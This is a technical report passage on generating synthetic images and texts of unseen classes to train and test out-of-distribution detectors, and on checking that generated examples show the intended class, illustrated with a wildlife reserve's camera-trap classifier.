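Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start with pure noise and remove it in a series of steps, usually guided by a text prompt. At each step the model predicts the remaining noise, and this prediction also gives a rough estimate of the finished picture.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, use an existing classifier to steer these steps, without any further training of the diffusion model. At step $t$, the model has a noisy image $x_t$ and an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the finished picture. The method runs the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and computes an unfamiliarity score $U$. It then finds the gradient of $U$, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest, and moves the image that way:

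$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} U(\hat{x}) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\mu_t\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} U(\hat{x})$$

The constants $\alpha_t$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ depend on the amount of noise at that stage, while $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ set the size of the push. One version of the method sets $U$ to the energy score with its sign reversed, so the push lowers the logits overall. The other uses the k-NN distance, so the push moves the picture's features away from those of the training images.

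The prompt names a known class, as in "A high-quality image of the hen". Without a prompt, the images tended to be too far from the known classes to be useful for training. The step size determines how far the image departs from an ordinary hen. Gao and colleagues show images for step sizes of 0.1, 2 and 5, which become steadily stranger in style and content. They combined 25 settings because images too close to the known classes are hard to distinguish from them, while those too far away are too easy to distinguish.

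Many of the generated hens had a distorted comb, feathers or claws. Most people would still call such a bird a hen, so "hen" is the right label. These pictures are acceptable in GOOD's original use, because GOOD is meant to produce changes in appearance as well as in class. But a tester interested in unseen classes would have to check every picture.

Published results also cover training on generated images. For a classifier of 100 ImageNet classes, training on 23,000 of them cut the average FPR95 from 49% to 31%. A new score that combined energy with k-NN distance cut it further, to 18%, so the images account for only part of the total gain. The weighting of the score's two parts depends on comparing the whole test batch with known images, which a system that receives one image at a time can't do.

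As with counterfactual images, the result is circular if the tester evaluates the pictures with the same score and classifier used to generate them. A larger step size makes the pictures look less familiar, so the share the system rejects depends on the step size the tester chose. The tester can use the pictures to check whether a different classifier or score gives the same result, provided that someone can say what they depict.

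### Working near the boundary

Two other methods from 2025 aim for images close to the edge of the known classes. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) first train an image encoder so that the features of a snail picture lie close to the text embedding of "snail", which is the list of numbers the diffusion model would normally receive for that word. The diffusion model can then turn altered features back into a picture. Starting from the features $z$ of a training image with correct label $y$, they repeat the step

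$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(z, y)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each step makes the correct label less likely. The number of steps until the label changes measures how close the image was to a boundary. If three snails need 4, 30 and 55 steps, the first is the closest. The method selects the images that need the fewest steps, pushes their features a few steps beyond the boundary, and decodes them.

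This procedure does not ensure that the generated image falls outside the known classes. The boundary separates one known class from another, so a snail pushed across it could become an ordinary copepod. Training on the images still helped a great deal on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 was 11%, compared with 40% for the earlier method Dream-OOD. With 100 ImageNet classes, the difference was much smaller (35% compared with 39%).

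Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the main object in a real photograph and keep its surroundings. Their method, SynOOD, works as follows:

1. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, lists everything in the photograph except the main object. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a leaf, a railing and a tourist.
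2. An inpainting model, a diffusion model that redraws parts of an existing image, receives the photograph and this list as its prompt.
3. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier computes the energy score of the new picture, and the gradient of that score adjusts the noise from which the inpainting model started.
4. The process repeats three times.

As printed, the formula for step 3 minimises a constant minus the energy score, so it makes the ResNet-50 score the new picture as more like the known classes. That would fit the aim of staying near the boundary, since the prompt removes the panda while the gradient keeps the picture close to those classes.

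A tester could use such pictures to check whether a classifier relies on the background. If the classifier still outputs "panda" when only bamboo and a railing remain, the bamboo is probably part of the reason. At the wildlife reserve, a tester could use the same method to remove a zebra from a picture of a waterhole, but the classifier's output for the empty waterhole would be little help in predicting its output for a donkey.

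### Naming the class

A tester who knows which class to expect can use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of it. The model takes a prompt and a seed (a number that determines the starting noise) and produces a picture that should show the class. This doesn't require the classifier's scores, so the tester can leave them out and keep them from influencing which pictures are generated.

If the list of classes is still incomplete, a language model can suggest names, though the wording of the request affects which names it suggests. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives a prompt for categories that look like a horse but are not directly related to it or in the same main group. This prompt should produce lookalikes from distant branches of a taxonomy, but it could leave out donkeys, so the reserve would have to ask for close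 relatives separately.

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a multimodal model shown pictures of the known classes suggests classes very similar to them, which was useful for near classes but failed for far ones. For far classes, the method prompts the model for ideas using text alone, generates pictures of those ideas, and includes the pictures when it prompts the model for more detail.

The suggested classes may be sensible and still not include the ones the classifier encounters. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) compares class names suggested by GPT-4o with classes held out of several datasets. For aircraft, GPT-4o suggested Airbus models such as the A220 and A320neo, while the held-out classes included the DC-3 and the Cessna 560. The paper considers the two lists similar in meaning, which was enough for training. In a test, however,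 pictures of an A220 only show how the classifier responds to an A220, and it might respond very differently to a Cessna.

A common template is "A high-quality photo of a" followed by the class name. The name alone may not be enough if it was rare in the generator's training data or has several meanings ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 systems on pictures of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Their ranking differed significantly from the ranking on standard image-generation tasks, so a generator's general reputation is an unreliable guide. The reserve should try several generators on its own class names, especially rarer ones such as bushpig.

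A description helps with both problems and can specify the setting. For instance, the reserve could ask for "a bushpig, an African wild pig with a shaggy reddish-brown coat and a pale mane, walking past a waterhole at night, photographed by a camera trap". The details should come from a field guide or an expert, because any error in the description will be repeated in every picture.

An image generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. *CSF* (2026) found that these choices differ enough between generators to identify them. Its prompts combine a vague attribute with a broad category and a specific condition that keeps the scene to one subject. For each prompt, it generates 30 images with different seeds and records how often each specific kind of thing appears. A tester who asks for "an antelope" may similarly get mostly one species, so the tester should specify the species and deliberately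 vary the age, pose, background and light.

One way to generate the images is from a grid of settings. Suppose the reserve writes prompts with five backgrounds and two times of day for each class, and runs each prompt with five seeds on two generators. This gives 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 100 images per class, or 1,100 for all eleven classes. *CSF* puts the cost of 1,260 images at about $50, so 1,100 would cost roughly $44 at the same rate. Images from the same prompt tend to look alike, so if the budget is tight, cutting seeds is better than cutting backgrounds.

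The reserve should choose the seeds before generating anything. Recording them with the prompt, settings and exact version of the generator lets someone else recreate the images. Using the same seeds for every class tends to make the compositions more alike, so the classes are easier to compare. The team has to remove any picture that doesn't show the intended animal, and should do so before seeing the classifier's answer. Otherwise they might be tempted to question only the surprising results.

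Using more than one generator is worthwhile because each has a recognisable look. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to identify which model had made an image. Its accuracy was 61% with only 10 training images per model. With the full training set, it reached 99% even on prompts of a type it was not trained on. Shuffling patches of the images barely reduced the accuracy, so the clues are not limited to the overall composition.

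If the reserve's classifier accepts 70% of one generator's cheetahs and 30% of another's, the average of 50% isn't a good estimate for cheetahs in general. The team first has to find out why the two sets differ. Close agreement between the two rates is more encouraging, though two generators trained on similar photographs could make the same mistakes.

### Classes that are hard to name

Some inputs are hard to describe. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dream the Impossible* that the most useful training images lie just outside the known classes, and that it is almost impossible to describe something without knowing what it looks like. For example, something halfway between a ladybug and another insect may have no name.

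Their method, Dream-OOD, picks points in feature space instead of words. It uses the same kind of encoder as BOOD, which places the features of an image close to the text embedding of its class name. The rest of the procedure is:

1. Find training images whose features are far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, since these probably lie at the edge of the known data.
2. Draw several random points around each of them.
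3. Keep the point with the largest k-NN distance.
4. Give that point to the diffusion model in place of the text embedding of the class name.

The spread of the random points controls how strange the pictures are. A picture based on a ladybug still looks much like a ladybug when the spread is small, but turns into something unrelated when the spread is large.

Du and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of making the same number of training images. One was to use the names of other classes, which for the 100-class ImageNet classifier were the remaining 900 ImageNet classes. The table shows AUROC on real unseen classes after training:

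| Source of the training images | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of other classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Average of two known class names | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| A known class name plus random noise | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Naming other classes gave the worst result in both columns. On ImageNet, it was slightly worse than using the energy score with an ordinary classifier that had no such training (89.5%). The classifier probably learned little about the boundaries of the known classes because most of the 900 classes were too different from them. Averaging two class names often produced pictures that still belonged to a known class.

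For a test, though, pictures made from words are better than pictures made from random points in feature space. A person can check whether a picture made from the word "donkey" shows a donkey, and if it does, "plains zebra" is definitely a wrong answer. A picture made from a random point has no intended subject to check. If it looks like a ladybug with odd markings, two people may disagree about whether "ladybug" is a mistake. Dream-OOD could still be a source of ideas for a test. If several of its pictures show a striped beetle, the tester can look for real striped beetles, or invent one, and then describe it in words.

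### Generating text

A text classifier needs a different approach, because changing a single word can alter the meaning of a sentence in unpredictable ways. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, use two stages, which they call novelty prompting. The first produces labels:

1. Give a language model the list of known labels and ask it to continue the list. For a news classifier the list might be "sport, business, politics".
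2. Repeat this several times and combine the answers, since a single answer tends to stay within one narrow group of topics.
3. Remove synonyms of the known labels with a thesaurus. If "joy" is a known emotion, "happiness" has to go.

The second stage generates the examples. For each one, the method picks a new label at random and prompts a language model to write a text with that label. The prompt also contains one real example from each known class, so that the new text has the right style and length. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3 for the labels and a smaller model, GPT-J, for the texts. They made 100,000 examples for each classifier.

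In a manual check of 400 generated news texts, only 41% came from new classes and about half came from known ones. Prompting without new labels did worse, with 26% from new classes. At least 70% of the generated labels were new on three of the four datasets, but only 40% were new on the fourth, a set of questions. A new label did not guarantee a matching text. For example, a text generated for the emotion "disappointment" includes the words "nothing is going to keep me from flying away", which sounds like the opposite.

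Training can tolerate this many errors if the penalty on generated texts is lenient. Xu and colleagues penalised their classifier only when it was more confident about a generated text than about a real one from a known class. This raised the average AUROC on real unseen classes from 71% to 79% and barely reduced accuracy. A stricter method, which required equal probabilities for all classes on every generated text, cut accuracy on the question dataset from 97% to 71%. In a test, however, if half the generated texts belong to known classes, the classifier is right to accept them, so the acceptance rate means little until someone has removed them.

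When Xu and colleagues gave the method the true name of the unseen class, so that it no longer had to guess labels, the average AUROC rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%. Training on real examples of that class raised it to 88.0%, so most of the shortfall came from the generated texts. The models in this study are old, and current ones would probably match texts to labels much better, but a tester still has to read a sample of the texts.

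Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a newer model, Llama 3 70B, and prompted it differently for near and far classes. For near classes, they included examples from the known classes in the prompt, because the new texts should come from the same domain. Those examples would be misleading for far classes, so they first had the model write a few texts of the new kind, then used these as examples in a second prompt. They then filtered out texts that were invalid, repetitive, or far too long or short.

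The team trained one detector on the generated texts and another on real texts of the unseen kind, then tested both on real texts. These are some of the FPR95 figures:

| Known texts | Unseen texts | Trained on real unseen texts | Trained on generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems (far) | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Sentences from film reviews (near) | 0.1% | 10% |
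| Online comments | ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset (near) | 5% | 13% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Adult content, drugs and weapons (near) | 22% | 56% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 51% | 66% |

Generated texts were as useful as real ones for maths problems but clearly worse for all the near classes. Comments and maths problems are easy to tell apart, so even a crude imitation of a maths problem is good enough. Distinguishing one kind of harmful exchange from another depends on finer details, which the generated texts apparently captured less well.

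Some of the gap may instead arise because the detector trained on real texts saw examples from the same dataset it was tested on, so it could learn that dataset's quirks, as in the fitted scores that Lee and Kang studied. The ToxiGen texts are also "real" only in a loose sense, since a language model wrote them. Still, the results give testers a reason to be most suspicious of generated text when the unseen class is close to a known one, and those are often the classes they care about most.

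The tester should name and define each class in the prompt, and vary the length, tone and supposed author of the texts, just as they would vary the backgrounds of pictures. Real examples help with style, but examples from known classes can pull the generated text towards those classes. If even two or three real texts of the unseen class exist, they are safer to imitate.

### Sampling or searching

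The most important choice for a test is whether to sample examples or search for them. A tester who samples fixes the class, prompts and seeds in advance and counts every valid example, while one who searches uses the classifier's responses to decide which examples to make or keep.

Sampling estimates the average acceptance rate for pictures the generator draws from these prompts, which may differ from what the reserve's cameras record. If half the prompts specify night-time, night-time pictures count for half the estimate, whatever their real share is. The tester can correct for such a difference by measuring the rate separately for each condition and weighting the results by each condition's real share.

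Searching is an efficient way to look for extreme cases, but it doesn't show how common they are. Suppose a generator draws mussel larvae and the classifier confidently labels 2% of them as snails. A random sample of 50 pictures has a 36% chance of containing none of these errors ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). A good search could find one quickly, but it could also find one if the classifier made the error on only one picture in 10,000. In both cases, the tester would see a mussel larva labeled "snail".

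Counterfactual images and GOOD search for pictures that are unfamiliar to the classifier. A tester looking for confident errors needs to search in the opposite direction, starting from the prompt "mussel larva" and using the gradient to raise the snail logit. This search can fail by turning the larva into a snail, which makes the label correct. It can also raise the logit by adding faint patterns that people don't notice, as in adversarial images. A picture is evidence of how the classifier treats mussel larvae only if it still shows a mussel larva and has no artificial patterns.

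A search doesn't need gradients. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes prompts, generates pictures and reads the classifier's score for each. It might request the same scene in different seasons to test whether the score depends on snow. This is one of the few systems in this report that use generated images to test a model. If the agent picks its next prompt because the last one got a high score, it is searching, and its average score can't be used as an acceptance rate. The same applies if a person makes 1,000 pictures and keeps the 100 with the highest classifier confidence.

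The two approaches work well in sequence. Suppose a search finds several mussel larvae that the classifier labels as snails, and all of them are lying on their side. The tester can turn this pattern into a prompt and sample new pictures of larvae, some on their side and some not. If the classifier accepts 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, the search has found a real weakness. If biologists estimate that 10% of larvae in real images lie on their side, the overall acceptance rate would be about 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. The tester must leave the pictures from the search out of this calculation, because the search selected them for being misclassified.

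Methods designed for training mostly search for difficult examples near the boundary, because a classifier learns more from these than from typical ones, and how often they occur hardly matters. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains a detector on street scenes with unfamiliar objects generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The detector learns to find such objects and give them all one extra label. There are exceptions, such as the benchmark that Mukhoti and colleagues generated with a GAN, but a tester who borrows a published method should first check whether it was designed for training or testing.

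### What each route can measure

| Route | What guides it | What a test can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing known classes (G-OpenMax) | Class codes, then a filter that uses the classifier | Responses to shapes between known classes, mainly for digits and symbols | Acceptance rates, because the filter removes some of the errors |
| Lowering the logits or leaving the known features (counterfactual images, GOOD) | The classifier's scores | Whether another classifier or score also finds the images unfamiliar | How often the guiding classifier makes confident errors |
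| Crossing a boundary between known classes (BOOD) | The classifier's loss | How small a change in features alters the label | The response to a particular unseen class |
| Replacing the main object (SynOOD) | A list of background items and the energy score | Whether the background alone leads to a known label | The response to a new object, or how often such scenes occur |
| Sampling at the edge of the known features (Dream-OOD) | Distance from the training images | Responses to strange images, as a source of ideas | Error rates, unless people can agree on what each image shows |
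| Naming or describing a class, with fixed prompts and seeds | The tester's prompts | Acceptance rate and absorption for that class, as this generator draws it | The rate on real images, or rare errors in a small sample |
| Raising a known logit while keeping the unseen class | The classifier's gradient | Whether a confident error is possible | How common the error is |
| Changing prompts in response to scores | Earlier results from the classifier | Which features or conditions may cause errors | How common they are, until the tester samples new images |
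| Listing new labels and writing texts for each | A language model's suggestions | Acceptance rate and absorption for each label, after removing texts from known classes | The rate on classes that the model didn't suggest |

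## Checking that the examples show the intended class

Suppose the reserve's team tries to generate 100 pictures of bushpigs, and its classifier confidently labels 40 of them as warthogs. If all 100 pictures show bushpigs, the classifier has a serious weakness, but if those 40 show warthogs, those labels are correct. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, so the team has to check the pictures.

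### How a generator misses the class

An image generator always produces a picture. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) points out that the generator has no way to indicate that it lacks the knowledge a prompt requires. A classifier that cannot reject inputs has a similar limitation.

A generated image may show a class similar to the one requested. In *Architecture inside the mirage* by Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), two architectural historians judged 600 images from five generators. Some prompts asked for capitals, the tops of classical columns. The generators got 95% of the ornate Corinthian capitals right, but only 5% of the plainer Doric and Ionic ones. The failed Doric capitals often had the carved leaves of Corinthian ones.

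*RADIANCE* (2026) describes a similar effect, called "prior dominance", for prompts that combine a common object with a rare attribute. A prompt for a dolphin with thorns tends to produce a usual-looking dolphin, with the thorns missing or merged with something else. A prompt for the reserve's antelope with zebra stripes could easily produce an ordinary antelope or a zebra.

Some pictures blend two classes. If a picture is half donkey and half zebra, it is unclear whether "plains zebra" is a mistake. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* describes a photographer who asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole "look better". The tool added parts of a red-winged blackbird, which led to a false report of that species in central Brazil.

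A generator can also add things that the prompt didn't mention. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real images with images that four older generators made from the same captions. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared too often in the generated images, and bird feeders too rarely. If a generator added a zebra to a picture of cattle, it would cause the same problem as the objects from known classes hidden in real test sets.

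Finally, the pictures may all show the right class but from the same typical view, such as a donkey standing side-on in sunlight. Each picture passes an individual check, so the team has to look at the whole set to notice the problem.

### How often generators draw the right species

*TaxaAdapter* (2026) measured how often generators produce the requested species. It compared three general-purpose generators with a version of the oldest one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, that also received taxonomic information. This information came from BioCLIP 2, a model trained to match photographs of organisms with their names and places in the tree of life. The table shows the share of pictures that a reference classifier recognised as the requested species:

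| Requested species | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | With taxonomic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 birds that BioCLIP 2 was trained on | 15.0% | 16.9% | 13.8% | 59.4% |
| 35 birds that it was not trained on | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 29.4% |
| 100 fish that it was not trained on | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% |

None of these species were in the images used to train the added component. The differences between the three ordinary generators are too small to matter. The percentages for the 16 birds fit ten pictures per species, which would mean the three generators scored 24, 27 and 22 out of 160.

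The reference classifier is a linear head on DINOv2 features, trained on a separate set of real photographs. A picture counts as a success if the classifier's top prediction is the requested species. On real photographs from the paper's main benchmark, this kind of classifier was right 72% of the time, so the score is not the same as the share of correct pictures. If the reference classifier also recognized 72% of the correct pictures of the 16 birds and passed no wrong ones, a score of 15% would mean that about 21% of the pictures were correct (0.15/0.72), which is still poor.

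The prompts account for part of the problem. They gave the full scientific classification, from kingdom to species, which few people would type. In a separate test on 500 species, common names such as "Brewer's sparrow" raised FLUX's score from 12% to 21%. On another set of 1,103 species, describing the organism's appearance in detail raised its score from 2% to 12%. Most of the pictures still failed the test.

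### Why rare and new classes come out worst

Diffusion models usually draw "a bird" well but often get "a Mountain Bluebird" wrong. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) attributes this to training data with many pictures of a few common subjects and very few of most others.

The architectural study found a similar pattern. Magrill and colleagues ranked 30 subjects by how common they are in architectural history and asked each generator for sets of four images. An average of 2.05 images per set were accurate for common subjects, compared with 0.76 for rare ones. All four images were accurate in 41% of the common sets and 4% of the rare ones. However, only five subjects were rare, and the ranking reflects architectural writing rather than the generators' training data. Rarity is not the only cause of inaccurate images, since Doric capitals are among the best-known forms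 in architecture.

The images in that study date from January 2025, but many newer generators still depict rare subjects poorly. Wang and colleagues tested nine systems on 651 prompts that require specific knowledge, such as the appearance of a recent mascot or a video game character. On a scale from 0 to 100, the open generators scored between 22 and 28, compared with roughly 60 to 75 on prompts that required no such knowledge. The easier prompts were ones that generators already handled well, which exaggerates the drop. Two commercial systems did far better on the hard prompts. GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.1 points lower on them than on the easier ones, and Nano Banana Pro fell from 75 to 65. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the systems' built-in search.

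A tester with a rare class should therefore try a generator that can search, or give the generator reference photographs. But generators sometimes copy the pose and background of a reference as well as the subject. Searching on every prompt also made pictures worse when the generator could already draw the subject.

These failures bias a test towards the classes that generators draw well. Suppose the reserve requests 100 pictures of donkeys and 100 of bushpigs, and 90 of the donkey pictures but only 10 of the bushpig pictures show the right animal. Of these correct pictures, the classifier accepts 27 of the 90 donkeys (30%) and 8 of the 10 bushpigs (80%). The acceptance rate is 35% if the team pools the correct pictures, but 55% if it gives each species equal weight. The team could generate more bushpigs until it has enough correct pictures, but those pictures may all look alike. At a minimum,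 the team should report how many pictures of each class passed the check.

Dropping the bushpig altogether and testing only on the remaining classes could make the classifier look better than it is. Image generators and pretrained encoders often learn from similar collections of web photographs, so if the generator draws a class badly, the encoder may also represent it badly.

A truly new class is the hardest to draw because the generator has no pictures of it to learn from. The results in *TaxaAdapter* fit this, since even the generator with taxonomic information did much worse on birds that were new to BioCLIP 2. But the ordinary generators also did worse on those birds, so the birds may just be harder to draw or recognise.

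Generated examples are also hardest to check when the class is new everywhere. If an invasive mussel is new to only one lake, testers can compare generated images of its larvae with photographs from biologists elsewhere. A product that nobody has designed yet has no photographs, experts or recognition model to check against, and an invented animal can be checked only against the tester's own description.

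### Blind labelling and expert review

The most direct check is to ask people what they see without telling them what the picture is supposed to show. "Is this a bushpig?" invites a yes. A better procedure for the reserve would be:

1. Mix the generated pictures with real photographs of the known classes and, where possible, of the unseen ones.
2. Hide the prompts and the classifier's answers.
3. Let each labeller choose from the known classes, the unseen classes, "other" and "cannot tell", and mark every animal or object on the list that appears.
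4. Have two people label each picture independently, and ask a third to settle disagreements.

Without the "other" option, labellers, like the classifier, would have to call a strange blend a donkey or a zebra. Removing all the pictures labelled "cannot tell" makes the set easier, and the classifier may make many of its mistakes on those pictures, so the team can calculate the result with and without them.

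Including real photographs among the generated images shows how reliable the labellers are. Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, gave six dermatologists a quiz with 20 generated images and 10 real photographs of common skin conditions. The doctors gave the intended diagnosis for 41% of the generated images and the correct one for 72% of the real photographs. Their errors on the real photographs suggest that poor image generation doesn't explain all their errors on the generated ones.

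The quiz also showed that a realistic image can fail to depict the intended condition. The doctors recognised every DALL-E 3 image as generated, but only 42% of those from the older DALL-E 2. Yet they gave the intended diagnosis for 57% of the DALL-E 3 images and only 25% of the DALL-E 2 images. The study used only ten images from each generator, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

Checking examples of unseen classes that are close to the trained ones often takes an expert. Most people can tell a donkey from a zebra, but fewer can tell a bushpig from a warthog, and hardly anyone can identify a mussel larva. The review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* reports that assessors judged 81% of 110 DALL-E 3 pictures of normal and malformed hearts to be anatomically wrong or fabricated. Someone without medical training would probably miss many of those errors.

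Experts should write down their criteria before they see the pictures, because their standard may change as they get used to the generator's version of an animal. For bushpigs, the criteria might include a pale mane and short tusks, and experts might reject pictures that show long curved tusks.

### Using a separate recognition model

People can check 1,100 pictures, but not 100,000. A recognition model can help if it was trained on real examples of the unseen class. The team should first test it on real photographs to measure how often it recognises a bushpig and how often it mistakes a warthog for one.

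Wrongly removing good pictures can distort a test as much as keeping bad ones. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated pictures of ImageNet classes with increasing amounts of snow and other changes, and needed to remove the ones that no longer showed the right class. They compared two automatic filters with human labels:

| Filter | Bad pictures removed | Good pictures removed |
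|---|---|---|
| Match between picture and class name, using CLIP | 90% | 36% |
| Combination of four measures | 88% | 12% |

The second, combined filter also used CLIP and DINOv2 features to compare each picture with its unaltered version, and removed the picture if at least two of the four measures gave a poor result. Many of the good pictures that the CLIP filter removed were hard to classify, so a ResNet-50 classifier appeared more robust on the CLIP-filtered set than on the human-checked set. With the combined filter, the results were close to those from the human labels.

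A high CLIP score is also weak evidence that the details are right. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), generated images had CLIP scores at least as high as those of real ones but were less useful for training classifiers. General-purpose language models can also rate images too highly. The biomedical review reports that ChatGPT-4o rated AI-made medical illustrations more favourably than human reviewers did. It is safer to use a model to sort the images and have people check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones.

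### When the tested classifier filters its own test

The classifier the reserve wants to test already recognises warthogs and zebras, but using it to remove bad pictures would make the test circular.

Take 100 correct pictures of donkeys. The classifier confidently labels 40 of them as zebras and has low confidence on the other 60, so the true rate of confident errors is 40%. Here is what different filters would do to that figure:

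| Filter | Pictures left | Confident errors left | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Remove pictures that the tested classifier confidently calls zebras | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Keep only pictures on which it is confident | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Remove pictures that a close relative calls zebras | 65 | 10 | 15% |
| Remove pictures that an unrelated model calls zebras | 65 | 26 | 40% |

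The last two models each mistake 35 donkeys for zebras. The close relative shares 30 of these errors with the tested classifier, so removing the 35 pictures it misclassifies removes most of the errors the test was meant to find. The unrelated model shares only 14, the number expected by chance, so removing its 35 leaves the tested classifier's error rate at 40%. In practice, even separately trained models tend to misclassify the same pictures, so some bias usually remains.

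Nguyen and Gupta (2024), in *Few-shot Algorithm Assurance*, filter in this circular way to test how well a classifier handles changes such as rotation when few real images are available. They train an image generator partly to produce images that the tested classifier labels correctly, then keep only those it labels with high confidence. They reason that an image looks more real if the classifier recognises it confidently. The method was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting which changes the classifier could handle. But it removes images that show the intended class and confuse the classifier, so it would be unsuitable for measuring confidence on an unseen class.

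This kind of bias can also arise in question benchmarks when developers keep only the questions that few models in a panel can answer. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member cannot gain from its own vote on which questions to keep. Its vote matters only when the other members' results put a question right at the threshold, and then the benchmark keeps the question if the member fails it and drops it if the member succeeds.

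Models closely related to those on the panel can be affected too. When half the panel came from one line of models, Li found a modest disadvantage for other models in that line that had not voted. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had warned that filtering a test with one model can overstate its difficulty for models with the same pretrained base.

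Two models trained on different labelled images can still make the same errors if they share an encoder. The plankton classifiers of Chen and colleagues use DINOv2, as does the reference classifier in *TaxaAdapter*. Checking generated plankton with such a classifier could discard some of the pictures that both models misclassify because of their shared encoder, and the test would then miss those errors. The checking model should have a different encoder, preferably with different pretraining data, and people should look at the pictures for which its label differs from the prompt.

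### Measuring variety

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025. They trained classifiers on these images and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt contained only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training sets, even though they were better at following prompts.

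The team used two measures, coverage and density, to find out why. Both use a small neighbourhood around each real image in feature space. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood, and density measures how crowded the neighbourhoods are with generated images. Suppose the reserve has 20 varied photographs of donkeys, but its 100 generated donkeys all fall in the neighbourhoods of just 4 of them. Coverage is then 20%, while density may be high because those 4 neighbourhoods are crowded.

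Many of the less useful training sets had high density and low coverage, meaning that the generator kept producing similar pictures. Detailed captions based on real photographs increased coverage. The generated images were also comparatively easy for classifiers trained on real photographs to label.

The generator that draws a species most accurately may not produce the most varied images. On 500 species, FLUX scored higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *TaxaAdapter*'s species test (12% against 9%). But FLUX's recall, another measure of how much of the real variety the generated images cover, was 0.06, compared with 0.33 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Asking for natural scenes made little difference.

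Low variety in the examples can bias a test in either direction. A test set that shows donkeys only from the side will understate the error rate of a classifier that rejects side views but labels rear views as zebras, and overstate the error rate of one that makes its mistakes on side views.

Measuring coverage requires real photographs of the class. Without them, the team can have labellers record the pose, age, background and lighting in each generated picture, and look for missing combinations. The team should also count near-copies.

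### Correcting for wrong content

If people have checked every picture, the team can remove the wrong ones. If people have checked only a random sample, the team can use the share of wrong pictures in it to correct the overall result.

Let $r$ be the observed share of pictures that get high confidence, $w$ the share that really show known classes, and $k$ the share of those that get high confidence. The rate we want is $u$, the share of correct pictures of the unseen class that get high confidence. The observed rate is a weighted average of $k$ and $u$:

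$$r = wk + (1-w)u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{r - wk}{1-w}$$

Suppose 40 out of 100 pictures get high confidence, but 20 really show known classes, which get high confidence 90% of the time. Those 20 account for about 18 of the 40. The remaining 22 are among the 80 correct pictures, so the rate for the unseen class is 22/80, or 27.5%. The answer depends heavily on the share of wrong pictures:

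| Pictures that really show known classes | High-confidence rate for the unseen class |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 34.4% |
| 20% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 18.6% |

At about 44%, the known classes would account for all the high-confidence results and the estimate would be zero. Beyond that, the estimate would be negative, which would mean at least one of the figures was wrong.

A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people check 50 pictures and find 10 wrong ones, the true share of wrong pictures could plausibly be from 9% to 31%, which gives a corrected rate between about 18% and 35%. If they check 200 and find 40 wrong ones, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between about 23% and 32%. Neither range accounts for the uncertainty in the observed 40%.

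The 90% figure also needs checking, because a classifier may be less confident on generated pictures of known classes than on real ones. It can be estimated directly from the classifier's confidence on the wrong pictures in the sample. If only 70% of them get high confidence, the corrected rate is 32.5% instead of 27.5%.

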